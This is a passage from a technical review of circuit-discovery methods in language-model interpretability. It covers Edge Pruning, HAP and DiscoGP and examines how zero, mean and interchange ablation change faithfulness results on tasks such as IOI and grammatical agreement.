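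| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Exact match, instruction | Exact match, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Exact match is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer. Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues describe this as matching the model's performance, but the exact-match scores show a larger difference. The instruction circuit gives a different answer from the model on 10% of prompts. If every answer is either "True" or "False", a 10% disagreement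 and a 2.75-point loss of accuracy mean that only the model is right on about 6.4% of prompts and only the circuit is right on about 3.6%, which partly cancel in the accuracy score.

The 653 shared edges make up 63% of the instruction circuit and 45% of the few-shot circuit. Two random edge sets of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. Each circuit also works fairly well on the other kind of prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that one mechanism explains much of the model's performance in both settings, and that further components are needed to explain the rest.

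A comparison with random edges is an easy test, though, because any two circuits for evaluating the same expressions would probably share many edges. Both have to process the same words and produce the same two answers. A better baseline would be the overlap between two training runs on the same kind of prompt. On GPT-2 Small, two such runs usually shared 50% to 70% of their combined edges, compared with 35% for the two CodeLlama circuits. The models and tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but some of the difference between the CodeLlama circuits could come from chance in training rather than from the prompts.

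*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) used a modified version of Edge Pruning, with squared error in place of KL divergence, on a small GPT-2-style model trained to predict numerical values. The circuits for predictions at two consecutive positions had no edges in common, which suggests that the model used mostly different mechanisms for them.

Each CodeLlama run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours. ACDC would take roughly 13,000 times as much computation on CodeLlama as on GPT-2 Small, or about 68,000 GPU-hours for 200 prompts.

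A circuit of more than a thousand edges is still hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region with two connected attention heads. In an expression such as "a or b", the first head attends from "or" to the token before it, and the second attends from "b" back to "or" and reads the first head's output. Together, the heads could compute the expression's value. The attention pattern is the same when "a" is a longer expression in brackets, which the model may not have evaluated yet. Bhaskar and colleagues speculate that the model guesses the value of "a", continues with the guess and checks it later, but they have not tested this.

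### Filtering edges by attribution first

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning to save time. Gu and colleagues did this in 2025 and called the combination hybrid attribution and pruning (HAP). HAP first scores every edge with EAP and masks those with very low scores. It then rescales the scores to between −1 and 1 and uses them to set the initial values of the masks, so Edge Pruning starts from a rough estimate of which edges matter.

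They tested it on IOI in GPT-2 Small, at a sparsity of about 94%:

| Method | KL divergence | Logit difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | – | 3.13 | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.190 | 3.48 | 2,921 s |
| HAP | 0.188 | 3.42 | 1,579 s |

HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and was about equally faithful. Edge Pruning scored 0.772 for accuracy when compared with the hand-made circuit, while HAP scored 0.759 and EAP 0.698.

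The main danger of filtering is that EAP may discard edges that Edge Pruning would have kept. S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name, are likely to be lost because they affect the answer only through other heads and EAP gives them low scores. EAP alone lost some of them at high sparsity. Gu and colleagues therefore set the threshold for the first step very low, and all four S-Inhibition Heads in the hand-made circuit remained after both steps. A cautious filter can thus preserve these heads, which is an advantage over EAP but not necessarily over Edge Pruning alone.

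The evidence for HAP comes from one task in one small model, and Gu and colleagues did not tune the threshold that sets how many edges reach the second step. They note that results may vary slightly with the generated training prompts, and the differences between HAP and Edge Pruning in the table are small enough that this variation could affect the comparison. They measured time but not memory, and memory is the more serious obstacle to using Edge Pruning on large models.

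## DiscoGP, which prunes weights and edges together

DiscoGP trains both edge masks and weight masks for the same task. Used alone, edge masks leave every weight in place and weight masks leave nearly every connection. Yu, Niu and colleagues introduced DiscoGP in the 2024 preprint *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, and Yu and colleagues published a revised version at the EMNLP conference in 2025.

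DiscoGP also differs from Edge Pruning by setting the contribution of removed edges to zero (zero ablation) in both training and testing, because Yu and colleagues want a circuit that works by itself. The method therefore needs no corrupted prompts.

The preprint calls the result a circuit, while the 2025 paper introduces the word "sheaf" for a set of edges and weights that preserves the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is switched off. The term is unrelated to sheaves in mathematics. A sheaf must work without the averaged or corrupted activations that an ordinary circuit may receive from outside it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen et al.), which shares several authors with DiscoGP, also uses the word for sets of edges alone.

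### Two masks and three losses

Let θ stand for the model's weights and E for its edges. DiscoGP searches for a mask

m = (m_θ, m_E)

with one entry, 0 or 1, for every weight and every edge. It multiplies each weight by its entry in m_θ and each edge's activation by its entry in m_E. In the one-block model with two heads, the MLP receives

m₁x₀ + m₂h₁ + m₃h₂

and processes this sum with weight matrices in which some entries are now zero. The heads that produce h₁ and h₂ have masked weights too. Only the embedding and the final layer that produces the logits have no masks, so GPT-2 Small needs about 85 million weight masks and 32,491 edge masks. The masks follow the Gumbel-sigmoid with a straight-through estimator, and according to the preprint, training alternates between weights and edges.

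The loss has three terms. The fidelity term rewards the masked model for giving the full model's answer:

L_fidelity = −Σᵢ log p_m(ŷᵢ | xᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is the full model's answer to prompt xᵢ, and p_m is the masked model's output distribution. Yu and colleagues object to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because it penalises a circuit for changes unrelated to the task. But their own term keeps falling until the probability of ŷᵢ reaches 1, so it rewards a circuit for giving ŷᵢ a higher probability than the full model does.

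The completeness term acts on the complement, whose mask is m̃ = 1 − m:

L_complete = −Σᵢ Σₖ (1/K) log p_m̃(yₖ | xᵢ)

where y₁ to y_K are the possible answers. This is lowest when the complement considers all the answers equally likely. With two names to choose from, a complement that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1 has a loss of 1.20. Swapping the two probabilities also gives 1.20, so the term discourages a complement that is reliably wrong as much as one that is reliably right.

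The sparsity term is the average probability of keeping a weight plus the average probability of keeping an edge:

L_sparse = (1/|θ|) Σ σ(lᵢ) + (1/|E|) Σ σ(lⱼ)

Each mask has its own trainable number l, and σ(l) is the probability that the mask is 1. Because the two averages are separate, removing one edge from GPT-2 Small lowers the term as much as removing about 2,600 weights. The total loss is

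L = L_fidelity + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse

and the researcher sets λ_c and λ_s.

DiscoGP's completeness term favours keeping backup routes, and nothing in ACDC or Edge Pruning does. If edges A and B are redundant, the fidelity and sparsity terms together favour keeping A and dropping B. But B is then in the complement, which can still assign "Mary" a probability of 0.9. Moving B into the sheaf adds one edge but lowers the completeness loss from 1.20 to 0.69.

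However, a sheaf can also lower that loss and pass the completeness test without including the backup, B. If A and B both depend on an earlier edge, the sheaf can include A and that earlier edge and leave B out. The complement then fails because B has no signal to carry.

### Deleting unreachable parts

None of the three terms requires the surviving edges to form a connected graph. In the one-block model, training might keep the edge from head 1 to the MLP but remove the edge from the MLP to the output. The edge from head 1 then has no effect on the output, but it still counts towards the sheaf's size.

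After training, DiscoGP therefore deletes every component whose weights are all masked. It then searches backwards from the output and deletes any edge that the search doesn't reach, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. In the preprint, DiscoGP also deletes parts that can't be reached from the input. This is slightly less safe, because a component with no input can still add a constant to the residual stream through its bias terms, and later components may use that constant.

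### Results on GPT-2 Small

Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP with four other methods on three kinds of task. They ran each search five times and averaged the results.

The grammar prompts come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. In two of the six sets, the model chooses a reflexive pronoun that matches the subject in gender ("Katherine can't help" *herself*, not *himself*) or number ("Susan revealed" *herself*, not *themselves*). In the other four, it chooses a noun that matches "this" or "those", as in "Raymond is selling this" *sketch*. Some of these include irregular nouns, such as *cacti*, and some include an adjective before the noun. IOI is also a choice between two words, so chance accuracy is 50% on all seven tasks.

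For factual recall, the researchers used 9,543 prompts, such as "The capital city of Canada is", from 12 relations in the PARAREL dataset. The model must produce the right word from its whole vocabulary, so chance accuracy is close to zero. They kept only the prompts that GPT-2 Small answers correctly.

Each cell gives the accuracy with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The brackets give the percentage of edges kept, or the percentage of weights kept for weight pruning. For DiscoGP, they give both percentages, with edges first.

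| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge pruning | Weight pruning | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 51.6 (2.45) | 58.3 (3.48) | 100 (2.97) | 98.4 (1.87) | 100 (2.03, 1.79) |
| Pronoun gender | 83.3 (6.48) | 89.3 (4.88) | 88.4 (6.62) | 97.1 (3.01) | 98.5 (3.88, 1.58) |
| Pronoun number | 81.0 (6.26) | 95.3 (8.66) | 87.9 (2.78) | 97.7 (2.79) | 99.7 (1.94, 1.36) |
| Noun | 85.3 (7.35) | 85.7 (9.83) | 83.7 (2.27) | 95.3 (0.28) | 95.3 (1.92, 0.19) |
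| Irregular noun | 62.7 (6.61) | 60.0 (8.92) | 67.1 (2.46) | 94.3 (0.26) | 95.8 (1.68, 0.24) |
| Noun after adjective | 82.4 (7.04) | 83.5 (9.90) | 50.3 (7.14) | 94.7 (0.57) | 95.5 (5.71, 0.52) |
| Irregular noun after adjective | 50.2 (9.46) | 60.7 (6.89) | 56.3 (12.9) | 94.6 (0.57) | 95.1 (6.22, 0.50) |
| Factual recall | 1.0 (5.35) | 0.9 (5.92) | 90.4 (2.97) | 91.8 (2.83) | 93.1 (2.91, 2.77) |

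DiscoGP has or ties for the highest accuracy on every task. On IOI it keeps about 660 edges and answers every prompt correctly, while ACDC's circuit does little better than guessing. In the preprint, DiscoGP's accuracy on IOI stays near 100% until only about 1% of the edges remain.

A sheaf of this kind is still a large object. The IOI sheaf keeps 1.79% of the weights, which is roughly 1.5 million numbers.

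The 2025 paper also lists a KL divergence of 0.020 for the IOI sheaf. According to the preprint, which has the same value, this covers only the possible answers, not the whole vocabulary, so it is not comparable to the 0.19 to 0.25 that Edge Pruning reached in other studies.

### Why ACDC scores at chance

ACDC and EAP choose edges by substituting other activations, but Yu and colleagues tested the resulting circuits by setting the removed edges to zero. ACDC and EAP can therefore discard an edge whose constant signal the circuit needs in the test. DiscoGP avoided this mismatch because it trained its masks with the same ablation as the test and nearly the same measure. Yu and colleagues did adjust the thresholds for ACDC and EAP so that the circuits from both methods had more edges than DiscoGP's, which they regard as an advantage for ACDC and EAP.

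Chen and colleagues later ran ACDC on IOI with zero ablation in the search. Its circuits answered 87.5% of prompts correctly, compared with 51.6% in the 2025 table. The new circuits kept 6.76% of the edges instead of 2.45%, so their larger size may explain some of the improvement. In the same study, DiscoGP without weight masks reached 99.95% with 3.04% of the edges. The mismatch between search and test seems to account for much of ACDC's poor score, but ACDC still needs more edges than a trained mask to produce a circuit that works in isolation.

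With its usual interchange ablation, ACDC can do well even on larger models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the base model's accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. The ACDC scores in the table are evidence that its circuits don't work on their own, which is the claim Yu and colleagues care about most, but they are weak evidence that ACDC picked the wrong edges.

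Yu and colleagues also tested DiscoGP on IOI with mean ablation, and it again answered every prompt correctly, using 2.49% of the edges and 2.14% of the weights. They list ACDC's accuracy with mean ablation as 51.6%, but that row of their table looks like a mistake. Its accuracy and edge density are identical to ACDC's zero-ablation figures for IOI, and its KL divergence and complement accuracy to ACDC's figures for irregular nouns after an adjective.

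### The edge-pruning baseline

The 2025 paper attributes its edge-pruning baseline to Bhaskar and colleagues, but the results appear to come from an edge-only version of DiscoGP. For IOI, the baseline has an accuracy of 100% and a KL divergence of 0.032, and keeps 2.97% of the edges. Yu and colleagues' preprint has the same three figures in a row labelled "Edge pruning (DiscoGP)", meaning DiscoGP with its weight masks switched off. An appendix to the 2025 paper describes Bhaskar and colleagues' released code as equivalent to this setting, which may be why the label changed.

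Unlike Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning, edge-only DiscoGP fills removed edges with zeros, trains on the answer alone and has a completeness term. The IOI row therefore does not measure how well Edge Pruning performs, and the same is probably true of the other rows.

The complement's accuracies on IOI also appear to have been swapped between versions, possibly through a copying error. The preprint reports 57.5% for edge-only pruning and 50.0% for weight pruning, while the 2025 paper reports 49.9% for edge pruning and 57.5% for weight pruning.

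The baseline's accuracy on the grammar tasks is also suspiciously low. On nouns after an adjective, edge pruning scores 50.3% and ACDC 82.4%, with almost the same number of edges. This is odd because edge pruning trains directly on the quantity being tested, while ACDC searched with a different ablation. Edge-only DiscoGP scored 95.5% on the two pronoun sets in the preprint, but only 88.4% and 87.9% in the later paper.

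Chen and colleagues ran edge-only DiscoGP again on all six sets, with 20 random starts each. The brackets give the percentage of edges kept.

| Task | Edge-only, 2025 paper | Edge-only, Chen and colleagues | Edges and weights, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 88.4 (6.62) | 94.7 (2.42) | 98.5 (3.88) |
| Pronoun number | 87.9 (2.78) | 96.4 (2.21) | 99.7 (1.94) |
| Noun | 83.7 (2.27) | 96.7 (1.51) | 95.3 (1.92) |
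| Irregular noun | 67.1 (2.46) | 98.7 (1.75) | 95.8 (1.68) |
| Noun after adjective | 50.3 (7.14) | 96.4 (2.16) | 95.5 (5.71) |
| Irregular noun after adjective | 56.3 (12.9) | 95.0 (2.59) | 95.1 (6.22) |

The new circuits are smaller than the old edge-only ones and more accurate on every set. On nouns after an adjective, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 96.4% with less than a third of the edges. The low scores in 2025 probably reflect poor training settings rather than a limit of edge masks. The two studies may have selected their prompts differently, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. Still, edge masks alone come close to joint pruning on most of these tasks, which undermines the 2025 paper's case that also pruning weights makes sheaves more accurate.

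### What joint pruning adds to weight pruning

Weight pruning comes much closer to DiscoGP in the 2025 table. DiscoGP is at most two percentage points more accurate on any task, and the two are equal on regular nouns. They also keep a similar share of weights on most tasks.

The main difference is in the connections. Weight pruning leaves all the edges in place, while DiscoGP removes between 93% and 98% of them. The preprint also counts nodes, with each head split into query, key, value and output:

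| Task | Weight pruning | Edge-only DiscoGP | Joint DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | 72.7% | 17.2% | 16.9% |
| IOI | 93.6% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| Factual recall | 96.4% | 84.4% | 80.8% |

On IOI, a weight mask that keeps fewer than 2% of the weights still leaves almost every component in use. Adding edge masks reduces this to about a sixth of the components, which makes it much easier to trace how information moves, although accuracy barely changes. On factual recall, DiscoGP removes nearly all the edges and weights, but four-fifths of the components stay in use.

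Masking whole components removes fewer weights under zero ablation. The preprint also tested a version with one mask for each head and MLP, named after HISP, the method that scores heads for pruning. This version answered 99.2% of IOI prompts correctly, but only by keeping 71% of the weights.

Factual recall is also where joint pruning has its clearest accuracy advantage, although the main table doesn't show it. The 93.1% in that table is accuracy on the training prompts. The appendix reports accuracy on new prompts for each of the 12 relations. On average, DiscoGP scores 77.6%, weight pruning 72.7% and edge pruning 72.3%, while ACDC and EAP stay near 1%.

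A sheaf trained on some facts therefore gets about a fifth of the other facts wrong that the full model gets right. The loss depends on the relation. DiscoGP scored 95.6% on which continent a place is in, which has few possible answers, but only 57.7% on which country or region a city is the capital of. Yu and colleagues expected a gap because earlier research had traced individual facts to small groups of neurons. If GPT-2 Small stores each fact in a different place, a mask trained on Canada need not keep the weights for Portugal. In that case, the sheaf contains weights specific to the training facts as well as a general mechanism for recalling facts.

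### How much the complement's accuracy shows

When DiscoGP's sheaf is removed, the rest of the model scores 49.2% on IOI, between 39.2% and 51.7% on the grammar tasks, and 0.6% on factual recall. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the sheaves are complete.

The other methods pass the same test almost as easily. ACDC has no completeness term, yet its complement scores 50.6% on IOI and 0.6% on factual recall, and it stays well above chance only on pronoun number, at 67.0%. On IOI, neither ACDC's circuit nor its complement can do the task. The preprint's abstract claims that the complements of circuits from earlier methods still perform adequately, but in its results ACDC's complements score 54.6% on pronouns, 50.6% on IOI and 5.0% on factual recall.

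A likely explanation is that zeroing even a few important edges stops GPT-2 Small from doing these tasks, whatever else remains. Chen and colleagues found three edges that form a path from the input through the first MLP and a late attention head to the output. Cutting any one of them from the full model left IOI accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, even with more than 32,000 other edges intact. A circuit that contains two of these edges will therefore pass the complement test on IOI even if it omits most of what the model uses.

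In the preprint, the complement of the edge-only circuit scored 21.0% on pronouns, far below the roughly 50% expected on balanced prompts from a complement with no information about the task. Either the prompts are unbalanced and the complement always picks the same word, or the complement retains some information about the right answer that now makes the model less likely to choose it.

### Combining sheaves

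If sheaves are self-contained, it should be possible to combine them. Yu and colleagues tested this by merging the masks for two grammar tasks, keeping every edge and weight in either sheaf, and running the merged sheaf on both tasks. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 100%.

Merging sometimes lowered a sheaf's score. The sheaf for pronoun number scored 100% by itself but 80.3% when merged with the sheaf for irregular nouns. The sheaf for regular nouns, however, improved from 94.7% to 99.7% when merged with either pronoun sheaf. The tasks are all forms of grammatical agreement, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining unrelated abilities.

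Yu and colleagues also measured the overlap between sheaves by dividing the number of shared edges or weights by the number in either sheaf. The two pronoun tasks share 18.3% of their edges but only 0.9% of their weights. The noun tasks share 18% to 21% of their edges and 5% to 6% of their weights with one another. They suggest that edges direct the computation, which is similar for the two pronoun tasks, while weights store the information that differs.

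The comparison between tasks is weakened by the lack of a baseline. When Chen and colleagues ran edge-only DiscoGP twice on the same grammar task with different random seeds, the two results shared only 20% to 26% of their edges. Different tasks overlap almost as much, so an overlap of 18% may mean that two tasks use nearly the same connections, or that DiscoGP tends to pick certain edges whatever the task.

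### Other language models and speech models

All of Yu and colleagues' experiments use GPT-2 Small. Chen and colleagues also ran edge-only DiscoGP on Pythia-160M, a language model of similar size. The IOI circuits it found in Pythia-160M kept 7.1% of the edges and answered 80.1% of prompts correctly, compared with 3.0% and 99.95% for GPT-2 Small. DiscoGP's near-perfect results may therefore be partly due to testing on GPT-2 Small, the usual test model.

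*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) applied joint pruning to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two transformers that turn recorded speech into internal representations. The researchers added a small classifier on top and trained it for each task, because these models don't predict a next word. The table gives HuBERT's accuracy on new recordings. The full model has frozen weights and a trained classifier. In the random network, both HuBERT and the classifier have random weights, and training adjusts only the masks.

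| Task | Full model | Circuit | Weights kept | Edges kept | Circuit in random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced or unvoiced consonant | 94.1% | 96.9% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| Vowel (15 classes) | 79.8% | 89.2% | 7.6% | 3.3% | 77.3% |
| Consonant (24 classes) | 78.2% | 79.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 57.4% |
| Keyword | 97.8% | 91.4% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 79.7% |
| Emotion (4 classes) | 63.4% | 63.5% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 58.4% |
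| Genuine or fake speech | 95.0% | 96.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 89.0% |

The circuit does at least as well as the full model on five of the six tasks. The difference is larger for Wav2Vec 2.0, where a circuit with 3.1% of the weights and 0.6% of the edges reached 85.6% accuracy on vowels, compared with 55.3% for the full model.

Wei and colleagues present this as a benefit, and suggest that the masks remove noisy weights or act as a mild form of further training. For interpretability it is a warning, because a circuit that scores 30 points higher than the model cannot be a faithful account of what the model does. The random networks show that mask training can evidently build a solution to a task that the network never learned. Choosing which random weights and edges to keep gave 77.3% in HuBERT, while guessing among 15 vowels would give about 7%. In Wav2Vec 2.0, the random network reached 74.3%,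 well above the full pretrained model's score.

Wei and colleagues stress that circuits in the pretrained models were usually about 10 points better than those in random models, and sometimes up to 25. This gap is a better measure of what pretraining contributed than the circuit's accuracy alone. Yu and colleagues' 2025 paper does not make this comparison for GPT-2 Small.

Memory limits joint pruning much as it limits Edge Pruning. In the speech study, HuBERT did not fit on a 24-gigabyte GPU during the edge search. Wei and colleagues noticed that training usually switched off the edges from early blocks into later queries and keys, so they allowed queries, keys and values to receive edges from only the two most recent blocks. For a model with GPT-2 Small's layout, their formula gives about 12,400 edge masks instead of 32,491.

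HuBERT's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.5% on vowels and from 79.4% to 71.3% on consonants, while Wav2Vec 2.0's rose slightly on both. Restricting the MLPs' inputs in the same way did far more damage, leaving HuBERT at 8.3% on consonants. Wei and colleagues report that the milder restriction was also the best compromise for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Yu and colleagues' three kinds of task. They say this restriction does not change the circuits themselves, but a search cannot find edges that the researchers have already removed.

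## How the choice of ablation changes a circuit's faithfulness score

The same circuit can pass one faithfulness test and fail another. Miller and colleagues list six choices involved in any such test: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to substitute; which token positions to change; whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same combination of choices.

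### Retesting the hand-made IOI circuit

In its original test, the IOI circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found by hand recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. They had described the circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by mean-ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues reran the test with other settings:

| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage recovered |
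|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use interchange instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher than with the opposite order |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Much higher |

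The scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit makes the wrong name more likely than the right one, to above 100%, where the right name's lead is larger than in the full model. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' own description, with edges at specific positions, had a median well over 100%. This is surprising because ablating edges removes more of the model than ablating nodes does. Node ablation leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, so some of the connections that edge ablation removes must have been reducing the right name's lead. Miller and colleagues think that Wang and colleagues would have trusted their circuit less if they had seen this result, and might have chosen different edges.

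The last row of the table needs no change to the model at all. Suppose three prompts give these logit differences:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.03 |
| Circuit | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.67 |
| Percentage recovered | 80% | 75% | 1,000% | 385% |

Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 88%. Averaging the three percentages gives 385%, because the model barely prefers either name on the third prompt. Its difference there is only 0.1, and dividing by such a small number makes any circuit look far off.

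Real prompts vary in the same way. Miller and colleagues found a few on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. These extremes occur mostly because the model's own logit difference is close to zero on those prompts, but scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore average near 87% by overshooting the model's logit difference on some prompts and undershooting it on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

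The hand-made Docstring circuit's score was just as sensitive to the choice of ablation. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested the circuit by feeding the model a corrupted prompt and restoring the clean activations of the circuit's heads. This test is lenient because the restored signal can also leave those heads along edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, and the score was much better with mean ablation than with interchange ablation. Keeping the circuit only at its stated token positions lowered the score, although the same restriction had raised the IOI circuit's score. Researchers therefore can't correct for a difference in method by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

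### An edge that carries only token positions

In a trained model, nobody knows which circuit is correct, so a disagreement between two tests is hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues therefore used the compiled x-proportion model, whose program is known. At each position it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "y, x, z, x, w" gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. Only four nodes matter: the input, the first MLP, the second layer's attention head and the output.

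The head averages over the tokens so far, so it needs to know each token's position. It gets the positions through a direct edge from the input and uses nothing else that the edge carries. Positions are the same in every prompt, so interchange ablation, which swaps in an activation from a corrupted prompt, doesn't change the output, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation erases the positions and the program fails, so under that method the edge is included.

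Conmy and colleagues included the edge in their reference circuit but searched with interchange ablation, so ACDC was penalized for omitting an edge that its own test showed to be unnecessary. Miller and colleagues instead compared the searches with the interchange reference, which ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP all recovered perfectly. All three also perfectly recovered the reference circuit for the compiled list-reversing model. Miller and colleagues had also changed Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges instead of nodes, which probably helped, because two nodes can both be important when the edge between them is not. ACDC already worked on edges, so its improvement is clearer evidence that the mismatched reference had lowered the earlier scores.

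Neither reference is wrong, because the circuit needs the edge only if finding the positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues see the same choice in IOI. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. A set of prompts alone therefore doesn't define a best circuit, and overlap with a reference circuit can mislead if the reference was found with a different ablation.

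### The case for zeros

Yu and colleagues, who developed DiscoGP, argue in their 2025 paper that a circuit is rarely worth finding if it can't work alone. They therefore think it should not depend on interchange ablation, in which a circuit of a few hundred edges runs alongside more than 30,000 others that carry activations from a second run of the full model. Someone who extracts the circuit or combines it with another would no longer have those activations.

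They also argue that mean and interchange ablation remove too little. To show this, they compared the activations that each edge of GPT-2 Small carries before and after the replacement, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Both their 2024 preprint and the later paper give these averages:

| Task | Mean | Interchange | Unrelated sentence |
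|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| IOI | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Factual recall | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that supposedly removed edges may still carry a lot of task-related information to the output, which would make tests based on patching too easy to pass. The later paper adds that the two ablations do not substantially affect the model's performance, but the table does not report performance.

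Two nearly identical prompts should produce similar activations. For IOI, Yu and colleagues changed a single name, turning "John gave a drink to" into "Katie gave a drink to". The changed name is the tenth of 14 tokens in the example prompt. In GPT-2, a position receives no information from later ones, so the activations at the first nine positions are the same in both runs. If the similarity of 0.996 is an average over all 14 positions, the average over the other five is about 0.989. Wang and colleagues had replaced all three names, so the 0.996 figure does not describe the corruption in the original IOI test.

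An average over all edges can also hide large differences on the few that matter. If 99% of edges carried identical activations and the other 1% had a similarity of only 0.6, the average would still be 0.996. Even on a single edge, a small signal can change completely without affecting the similarity much. Suppose an activation is the sum of a large constant vector and a perpendicular signal 4.5% as long, whose direction indicates which name is the answer. Reversing the signal leaves the similarity at 0.996, although the signal now indicates the wrong name.

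Whether the answer leaks depends on what the corrupted prompt contains. If it uses three unrelated names, the corrupted run has no information about "Mary", so anything that identifies her has to come through the circuit. In the sports task, interchange-ablating every edge reduced accuracy to 0%, which suggests that the substituted activations didn't contain the answer there either.

Yu and colleagues' own IOI prompts are less reliable. All 15 templates they list mention the repeated name first, as in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", so the right answer is always the second name (their example prompt has the opposite order). Changing only the repeated name leaves "Mary" in second place. A component that simply promotes the second name would then help just as much with a corrupted activation as with a clean one. This is a flaw in the prompts rather than in interchange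 ablation, and mixing the two orders would remove it. The flaw also affects zero ablation, because a circuit can answer every such prompt correctly without detecting which name appears twice.

The similarity table therefore does not show that interchange tests leak the answer. But the argument that a circuit should work on its own doesn't depend on the table, and it is still a good reason to use zeros when the aim is to extract a working part of the model.

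### Why zero may not mean "nothing"

Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. Yu and colleagues attribute the noise to weaknesses in the circuits, which a strict test exposes. The opposing view is that a zero is an unusual signal. Zeroing a head removes any constant part of its output that later components rely on, so it can reduce performance even if the head contributes nothing specific to the task.

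In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give it contradictory information that it can't process sensibly.

In one example, a model chooses between two labels and relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5, a KL divergence of log 2 (about 0.69) from its original output. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model gives the right label a probability of 0 and the divergence is infinite. The component is equally important in both cases, and the difference is entirely due to spoofing, in which the replacement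 value gives the model false information about the input.

Zero ablation seems to measure something different from the other methods. Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn on IOI and ranked them by how much the output changed. The ranking under zero ablation correlated at only 0.59 with the ranking under interchange, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation. This doesn't prove that the zero-ablation ranking is wrong, because a component that supplies a constant the circuit needs is necessary if the circuit has to work alone.

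Li and Janson also weaken the common objection that zeros take a model outside its normal range. A model's activations depend so closely on one another that replacing any one of them nearly always creates a combination the model would never produce, even when the replacement comes from a real prompt, as in interchange ablation. Zeros would be neutral in a model trained with components randomly switched off, because it would have learned to treat a zero as missing information. But retraining this way changes the model under study and encourages it to spread each task over more components.

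### MLP layers and early heads in DiscoGP's circuits

According to the DiscoGP preprint, the method's edge-only circuit for IOI keeps all 12 MLPs. It also keeps more early-layer attention heads than the hand-made circuit, and drops many in the middle and late layers. Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers overlooked parts of the model needed for the task.

This conclusion is reasonable if a circuit has to work alone, because GPT-2 Small can't answer an IOI prompt without first turning tokens into usable representations, and the early layers do much of that work. Alternatively, the added components may supply background, like the edge that carries positions in the x-proportion model. Zero ablation forces the circuit to include whatever later components need on any text, while interchange ablation supplies the part that both prompts share. On this reading, the circuits would differ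 because the two methods require them to do different things.

The hand-made circuit is also weak evidence that MLPs are unimportant. Wang and colleagues expected IOI to need only attention, because it involves moving names from one position to another. They treated the MLPs as part of the paths between heads and didn't test whether to keep them.

Results under interchange ablation are mixed. Haider and colleagues ran node pruning with corrupted activations and kept six of the 12 MLPs on IOI, as one would expect if the other six mostly supply background. Edge Pruning also used corrupted activations, but it left every MLP with at least one connection. Zero ablation therefore can't be the only reason a circuit keeps all the MLPs, and a single remaining edge to an MLP may be weak evidence that the MLP matters.

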